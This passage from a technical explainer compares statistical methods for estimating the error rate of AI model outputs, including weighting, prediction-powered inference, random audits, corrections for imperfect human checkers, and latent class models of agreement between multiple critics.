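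The bias is large in medical-record studies, which often review every patient an algorithm flags and few or none of the others. In 162 simulated scenarios, Tang and colleagues found that ignoring the unequal review rates overstated sensitivity by an average of 13 percentage points and understated specificity by 38. With the correct weights, the sensitivity bias fell to about half a percentage point, and the 95% intervals contained the true value 94% to 96% of the time.

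### Combining many verdicts with few human labels

Inverse-probability weighting estimates the total without separate groups by weighting each checked output by one divided by its chance of selection. In the example, a flagged output had a 1 in 40 chance, so each of the 120 errors found among the flagged outputs counts as 40. An unflagged output had a 1 in 160 chance, so each of the ten errors found among the unflagged outputs counts as 160. The total is again 6,400.

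Weighting lets the developer vary the chance of checking an output based on anything they record, such as the answer's length or the critic's severity rating. The developer must know each output's chance of being checked, and none can be zero. Very small chances are also risky, because if the developer checks only one in 1,000 of some kind of output, a single error found there adds 1,000 to the estimated total.

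Prediction-powered inference takes the critic's average verdict over the whole pool and corrects it with a small random sample that people have also judged. Suppose people check 1,000 outputs drawn at random from the pool. They could expect about 200 flagged outputs, 48 of them wrong, and 800 unflagged ones, 16 of them wrong. The critic flags 20% of this sample, but only 6.4% contains an error, so the flag rate is 13.6 percentage points too high. Subtracting this difference from the pool's flag rate of 20% gives an estimated error rate of 6.4%.

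In this basic form, the method would give a margin of about 2.4 points, wider than the 1.5 points from the 1,000 human judgments alone, because the critic's many false flags add noise to the correction. A tuned version shrinks the critic's verdicts before using them. The best multiplier here is about 0.22, the difference between the flagged and unflagged error rates, and it reduces the margin to about 1.4 points. Chen and colleagues prove that for yes-or-no verdicts and large samples, the tuned version is as precise as any estimator can be with randomly chosen labels. The efficient estimator they derive uses the error rate within each verdict group, so in this case it is the same as the two-phase formula. Checking more flagged outputs than a random draw would include reduces the margin to the 1.2 points of the original example.

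Chen and colleagues also compared the methods on human preferences between pairs of chatbots, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges and human labels for 10% of the comparisons. The tuned method gave 90% intervals 0.27 to 0.30 wide, compared with 0.35 to 0.44 for basic prediction-powered inference and 0.76 to 0.96 for the Rogan–Gladen correction. But each dataset had only 41 to 49 human labels, and by the usual formula those labels alone would give an interval about 0.24 to 0.26 wide, narrower than any of these. The judges were too weak to add much, with a Youden's index between 0.14 and 0.46.

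Choi and colleagues found a similar result for judges of multiple-choice answers. Calibrating a judge and applying the Rogan–Gladen correction seldom took fewer human labels than labeling a random sample of answers. It did so for only 6 of 56 pairs of an answering model and a judging model on a text benchmark, and for none on a benchmark with images.

### Prediction with a random audit

Ameur and colleagues combine weighting with prediction. Their estimator gives every output a predicted chance of error and corrects the prediction wherever a person has checked. Suppose a model predicts a 5% chance of error for an output that does contain one, and the developer checks it with probability 0.1. The output counts as 0.05 if nobody checks it and as 0.05 + 0.95/0.1 = 9.55 if somebody does. On average over the random draw, it counts as 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 9.55 = 1, which is correct. The prediction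 cancels out, so a bad prediction makes the estimate less precise but not biased, as long as the model has not learned from that output's own label.

Ameur and colleagues compared this estimator with their group-by-group correction of 48 kinds of simulated agent runs. The correction's mean error in the estimated success rate fell from 0.188 with 600 calibration labels to 0.077 with 4,800. Checking a random 12% of the runs under evaluation kept the mean error between 0.018 and 0.020.

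The comparison shows that labels from the right population were more useful than a large number from elsewhere, but not that the audit needed fewer labels, because the researchers don't report how many runs the 12% amounted to. In another simulation, a single correction for all four agents was off by up to 0.245, even though it used the judge's exact accuracy on the calibration data. It never ranked the agents correctly in 250 attempts. With random audits, the largest bias was below 0.003. The data were partly synthetic, and the researchers took the expert labels as true.

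Random checks can still mislead a developer who keeps looking at the results and stops once the interval seems narrow enough. Ameur and colleagues simulated 200 audits of up to 3,000 runs and recalculated the usual 95% interval after every run. The interval contained the true value every time in only 53.5% of the audits. A confidence sequence, which is a wider interval designed for repeated looks, did so in 99.5%. A developer who plans to check 1,000 outputs should either finish them all before calculating the interval or use a confidence sequence.

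Stopping the checks early can save money if the developer only wants to know whether θ is above or below some limit. Ham and colleagues designed a policy that decides, item by item, whether to ask a model, a person or both, and stops when the evidence is strong enough. In their numerical examples, the policy cost up to 39% less than using only models or only people, whichever was cheaper.

### An error rate relative to the checker

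All of these estimators assume that the human verdict is correct. Tang and colleagues state this assumption about their chart reviewers, who looked for clinic notes in which a doctor had documented a recurrence. A recurrence that no doctor wrote down would therefore count as no recurrence.

The assumption is weakest for the unflagged outputs. People checking flagged outputs have a critique that points to a possible problem, while those checking unflagged outputs have only the question and the answer, as the first rater did. If they also have the same training as that rater and about the same time, they will tend to miss the same errors. The next table shows how missed errors affect the example, where checkers found errors in 2% of the unflagged sample. We assume that they judged the flagged sample perfectly and never faulted a correct output.

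| Share of unflagged errors that checkers find | Actual unflagged error rate | Actual θ | Actual recall of the critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2% | 6.4% | 75% |
| 70% | 2.9% | 7.1% | 68% |
| 40% | 5% | 8.8% | 55% |
| 20% | 10% | 12.8% | 38% |

The audit gives 6.4% in all four rows, with an interval from 5.2% to 7.6%, and more checks of the same kind would only narrow the interval around 6.4%. The critic also looks better than it is, because errors that both the critic and the checkers missed aren't counted against it.

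False alarms instead make the estimate too high. If unaided checkers wrongly fault 1% of correct outputs, about half of the ten errors they reported in the unflagged sample aren't real, and at 2% all ten could be false. Both problems may affect OpenAI's 6% figure, the share of flawless-rated answers that second contractors marked down without a critique.

If the developer knows how often checkers miss errors and how often they fault correct outputs, the Rogan–Gladen formula can correct their verdicts just as it corrects a critic's. Choi and colleagues calculate that the correction multiplies the variance of the estimate by 1/(s − a)², where s is the share of actual errors that checkers report and a is the share of correct outputs that they wrongly fault. If checkers find 40% of errors and fault 1% of correct outputs, the variance grows by a factor of about 6.6 and the confidence interval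 becomes about two and a half times as wide. Uncertainty in s and a widens it further.

### Stronger checks

The estimate includes only errors that the checkers can find, so the developer needs checkers who can find more than the first rater did. Sampling makes it practical to spend longer on each output. Checking 1,000 sampled outputs for three hours each would take 3,000 hours, while giving all 100,000 outputs another ten-minute rating would take almost 17,000.

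Giving checkers more time may not be enough, since the CriticGPT contractors missed many planted bugs even in long reviews. As when checking critiques, it is better to run code or look up facts where possible. But unflagged outputs have no critique identifying a suspect claim, so the checker has to look up every factual claim in the answer, and test code on inputs the first rater didn't try or with hidden tests like Dong's.

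Where neither is possible, several experts can judge the same output independently and then discuss their disagreements, as Brunello and colleagues' reviewers did. Using several people doesn't guarantee a correct label, though. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) used a benchmark in which at least two people judged every answer and a third settled disagreements. They still found items whose published labels were hard to defend.

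A developer could also run a second critic on the unflagged sample, tell it to report anything suspicious, and have people check its reports. Its many false flags would be tolerable in a sample of 500, but it would miss some of the same errors as the first critic, so people would still have to search the outputs themselves.

Using strong checks on only part of the sample saves less than it seems to. If experts re-examined 100 of the 500 unflagged outputs, they would see about two of the ten errors that the ordinary checkers found, and perhaps a few new ones. Those are far too few errors to estimate what share the ordinary checkers miss.

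### Estimating errors from agreement alone

Latent class models are meant to estimate θ without a trusted checker. They treat the truth about each output as unknown and estimate θ, along with every rater's recall and specificity, from how often the raters agree. Dawid and Skene gave a well-known version in 1979. The standard form assumes that raters err independently, so once we know whether an output contains an error, knowing one rater's verdict doesn't help us predict another's.

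Two raters are not enough, because they provide only three numbers (the two flag rates and the share of outputs that both flag) and the model has five unknowns (θ and each rater's recall and specificity). Suppose two equally good critics each flag 15% of outputs, and 4.5% are flagged by both. All three rows of this table fit those numbers exactly.

| θ | Each critic's recall | Each critic's false-flag rate | Outputs that a third such critic and the other two would all flag |
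|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 11.6% | 2.7% |
| 10% | 60% | 10% | 2.3% |
| 30% | 38% | 5.2% | 1.6% |

A third critic makes it possible to tell the rows apart, because the share of outputs that all three flag depends on θ. Three raters provide seven numbers for seven unknowns. Ameur and colleagues solve for the unknowns by comparing the three-way agreement with the pairwise agreements, which requires every rater to do better than chance. The original human rater can't be one of the three, because they gave every output in the pool the same verdict.

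The method underestimates θ when the critics share blind spots. Suppose θ is 10%, but half of the errors are undetectable to all three critics, which flag those outputs only as often as correct ones. The model cannot distinguish these errors from correct outputs, so it estimates θ at 5%. Shared false flags raise the estimate, because the model treats agreement as evidence of a real error.

Ameur and colleagues simulated three judges whose mistakes became increasingly correlated. The mean error of the latent class estimate rose from 0.0085 to 0.0343, but it stayed below 0.01 when people checked a random 10% of the runs. The strongest correlation they simulated was 0.231, whereas an earlier analysis of real judges reported values from 0.41 to 0.70. They cite that analysis but did not rerun it, and it may have measured the dependence differently.

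The problem is worse when the raters are repeated answers from one model. Zhang and Martinez collected 52,500 judgments from seven open-weight models, which judged each answer to a reasoning question ten times. On the half of their data with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, a model's ten judgments of an answer carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. This consistency made the judges look accurate under the standard model, which underestimated their combined error rate in all 42 settings, by a median of 31 points. Its 95% intervals for the share of wrong answers that a judge accepts never contained the value calculated from human labels. Adding judgments didn't help in a simulation with highly correlated answers. The true combined error rate was 25%, and the standard model estimated about 3% with either three or twenty judgments per item.

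Zhang and Martinez propose a model with an extra parameter for the correlation. It needs at least five judgments per item, and on the balanced data its intervals for the share of right answers contained the correct value about 90% of the time. It still fails when the judges can barely tell right answers from wrong ones. When their Youden's index was below 0.2, the estimated share was off by 34 percentage points on average, compared with 3 when the index was above 0.8. The judges were small models working on one kind of task, so the numbers may differ for a strong critic.

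Human labels for 10% of the items reduced the average error in the estimated share of right answers from 12 points to 3 in the settings where the judges did better than chance. This somewhat overstates the benefit, because the researchers chose the labelled items so that right and wrong answers appeared in the correct proportions, which a developer couldn't do in advance. They recommend using prediction-powered inference or a similar method to estimate an overall rate whenever a random sample of trusted labels is available, because these methods need weaker assumptions.
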